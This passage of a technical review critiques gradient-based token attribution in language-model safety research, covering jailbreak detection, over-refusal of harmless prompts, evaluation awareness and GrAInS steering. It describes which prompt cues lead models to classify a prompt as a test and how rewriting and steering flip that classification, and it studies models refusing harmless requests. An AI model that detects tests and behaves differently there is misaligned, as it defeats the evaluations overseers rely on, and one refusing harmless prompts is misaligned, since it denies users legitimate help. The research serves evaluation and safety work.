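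The highlighted tokens are less useful as an explanation. In the displayed examples of one kind of jailbreak, they all fell within the text the attacker had added. On ordinary questions, and on harmful requests without a jailbreak, they were mostly punctuation or words such as "How", "What" and "Please". The method always highlights a quarter of the tokens, so a highlight doesn't indicate an attack. The gradient's length also doesn't show direction, so a highlighted token may have made compliance more or less likely. Both limits apply to IBM's *Token Highlighter Jailbreak Inspector*, which offers the method for inspecting prompts.

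Gradients can also help attackers, so Hu and colleagues tested the defence against attackers who knew how it worked. Attack success rates rose by at most about 0.1 on Vicuna and 0.02 on Llama 2.

### Harmless prompts that models refuse

Yuan and colleagues wrote 340 safe prompts and 240 unsafe ones, and labelled the words in each that might cause a refusal. One safe prompt asks how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights. They used SHAP, feature ablation (a form of occlusion) and integrated gradients to find the trigger words for four Llama models. They then told the models to ignore those words, rephrased the prompts, or reduced the attention the words received.

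These remedies made the models answer more of the safe prompts, but Yuan and colleagues warn that the remedies may also weaken protection against unsafe ones. The improvement is indirect evidence that the scores identify the words that trigger refusals. An instruction to ignore "strangle" also implies that the request is harmless, so it could help even if "strangle" were the wrong word. Comparing it with an instruction to ignore a randomly chosen word would separate the two effects.

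In *EVOREFUSE*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) used gradient lengths to explain why Llama 3.1 8B refuses harmless prompts. In a request for "a dangerous cake that could explode with flavor", "dangerous" and "explode" scored highest. When Wu and colleagues replaced these words with "bold" and "burst", the model answered. It also refused to explain how to "bomb" a school test but answered when the word was "fail".

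These swaps test the scores by intervention, but only on a few hand-picked examples. The cake example changes two words at once, and none of the displayed pairs swaps a low-scoring word for comparison. The model also sampled its answers with high randomness, so it could refuse one prompt and answer the other by chance.

Wu and colleagues conclude more broadly that models refuse because they focus on sensitive words and neglect the context. Across their 582 test prompts, words such as "Manipulate", "Exploit" and "Fraud" scored highest. But an automated search had produced these prompts, partly by inserting sensitive words and keeping the versions most likely to cause refusals. The top words therefore reflect the search as well as the model.

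Ordinary wording can trigger a refusal. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) took harmful prompts used in safety training, removed the explicitly harmful words and treated the remaining wording as possible triggers. The models' internal vectors for this wording were closer to those for harmless queries they refused than to those for harmless queries they answered. A high score on an ordinary phrase may therefore be correct, although closeness alone doesn't show that the phrase caused the refusal.

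Zhang and colleagues provide the strongest test of how single words affect refusals. They took harmless prompts that a model refused, deleted each word in turn, and found the one whose removal most reduced the internal refusal signal. They then replaced that word with a synonym and sampled ten answers to each version of the prompt. The refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing a word that had little effect on the signal changed the rate by at most 2 points.

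Some of these synonyms changed the request. A separate language model classified only 61% of the edited prompts as still asking for the same thing, compared with 86% for the control edits. On the prompts that passed this check, refusals still fell by 2 to 16 points. So single words do affect refusals of harmless prompts, but the effect is smaller than in the first figures. Zhang and colleagues chose the words by deletion, so the experiment shows that such words exist but not whether gradients would find them.

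### Prompts that look like tests

Safety tests are less informative if a model can detect that it is being tested and behaves differently. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* used integrated gradients to identify which parts of a prompt led Phi-3 Mini and Phi-3 Medium to classify it as a test. Each prompt told the model to read a text and answer with one word, "Evaluation" or "Deployment". The attribution target was the difference between those two words' logits.

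This target suits the question the model was asked, but the scores explain only how the model classifies a text when told to. They can't show whether it would notice a test without being asked, or whether noticing would change its behaviour.

The path had 50 steps and started from a baseline of zero vectors, which, according to the study's description, replaced the instructions as well as the text. The model therefore had no question to answer at the start of the path. The study then set the instructions' scores to zero so that only the text received scores, but the remaining scores don't add up to the effect of the text. Keeping the instructions fixed in the baseline would have solved both problems.

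In Phi-3 Mini, the top 5% of tokens accounted for about 70% of the attribution, compared with about 45% in Phi-3 Medium. The study concludes that the smaller model matches superficial patterns and the larger one uses more of the context. The models' written reasoning is consistent with this. But concentrated attribution alone doesn't show that a model relies on superficial patterns, because the top tokens could be meaningful words. Two models are also too few to establish a trend with size.

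The study made its word lists by combining the scores over 300 prompts and dropping tokens that appeared fewer than three times. Another language model wrote the prompts in two contrasting styles. The test versions used bracketed answer options, headings such as "Task:" and placeholder names such as "Exampleville", while the deployment versions mentioned colleagues, products and software problems. The lists can show which of these planted differences the classification responded to, but not which cues matter in real safety tests. They also can't separate cues that always appeared together, such as bracketed options and a final "Answer:".

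The study did follow up with an intervention. A language model rewrote 200 prompts that the tested models had confidently classified as tests, using phrases from the lists as inspiration. The study also tried activation steering, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to push its output in a chosen direction. The table shows how often the classification changed to "Deployment":

| Model | Rewriting | Steering | Both |
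|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 Mini | 59.5% | 23.5% | 69.5% |
| Phi-3 Medium | 48.0% | 41.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 46.5% | 17.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.0% | 15.5% | 76.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 40.5% | 39.0% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 39.0% | 25.5% | 63.0% |

Rewriting worked on Gemma and Llama too, but this doesn't establish that word lists from Phi-3 transfer to other models. The rewriting model also had instructions to remove all testing language, invent realistic names and present the task as, for example, an email, and these could have produced most of the changes without the lists. The experiment shows that rewording a whole prompt changes the classification, but it doesn't test any listed word. Rewriting the same prompts without the lists, or with randomly chosen phrases, would measure what the lists add.

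### GrAInS

*GrAInS* uses token scores to build steering vectors. Its target is the log-probability of a preferred response minus that of a dispreferred one, such as a true and a false answer to the same question. The method then works as follows:

1. Compute integrated gradients with five steps, and pick the three tokens that most favour the preferred response and the three that most favour the other.
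2. Replace each group with the baseline in turn, and record how the internal vector at the last position changes in every layer.
3. Repeat this for 50 examples, and use principal component analysis to find the main direction of change for each group.
4. Subtract one direction from the other, and add the result to the model's activations while it writes, keeping each activation's original length.

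Anyone implementing the third step has to set the sign of each principal component deliberately, because a component and its opposite fit the data equally well. Subtracting two components with arbitrary signs could steer the model in the wrong direction.

The study checked its scores by removing tokens on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that often attract false answers. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, removing the tokens with the most negative scores strengthened the preference for the true answer, while removing those with the most positive scores weakened it. General damage from missing tokens can't easily explain these opposite effects, which is good evidence that the signs are right, even with only five steps.

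Steering raised Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on TruthfulQA by 13.22% and on Toxigen, a test of recognising toxic text, by 9.89%. It also lowered the hallucination rate of LLaVA 1.6 7B, which processes pictures and text, from 0.624 to 0.514. The Llama model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell by 0.12%, compared with 17.78% for an earlier steering method.

These gains show that the steering vectors are useful, but they reveal little about any single token because each vector combines 50 examples. The gains also concern truthfulness, toxicity and hallucination, not refusals. The same target could apply to over-refusal, with a helpful answer as the preferred response and a refusal as the other.

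### Other contexts and other models

A word that scores high in one prompt may have little effect in another. XSTest, a set of prompts for measuring over-refusal, contains safe and unsafe prompts in which "kill" has the strongest effect on the refusal signal. Zhang and colleagues found that the signal still separated the safe prompts from the unsafe ones almost perfectly, so the models process "kill" together with its context.

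Zhang and colleagues also ranked 71,583 words by how much each one shifted the signal in Qwen3.5-4B when appended to a prompt. "Bomb" ranked higher than 97% of words on harmless prompts that the model tended to refuse, but higher than only 70% on harmless prompts that it almost always answered. The rankings from the two sets of prompts had a correlation of 0.32. Some words that ranked high only on the second set, such as "proteins" and "phytoplankton", didn't change how often the model refused.

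A trigger word may also change how the model interprets the request. When Zhang and colleagues added sexual terms and slurs to harmless prompts, the refusal rate was 37 percentage points higher than when they added neutral words. In 98.6% of these refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. It may have been refusing a different request from the one the user intended, so the result doesn't show that it ignored the prompt's meaning.

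Rankings differ between models too. The other seven models' rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at 0.36 to 0.76, and the highest correlation was for a larger model from the same family. Sixty words were in the top 1% for all eight models, so some triggers are widely shared. But for five of the other seven models, the model's own ranking predicted changes in refusals better than Qwen3.5-4B's did.

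To explain why a model refused a harmless prompt, a developer should therefore compute scores for that prompt on that model, then replace the highest-scoring words one at a time, trying several synonyms for each. Replacing a few low-scoring words as well shows how much any edit changes the result. The developer should sample several answers to each version and judge refusals from the full answers, not just their openings.
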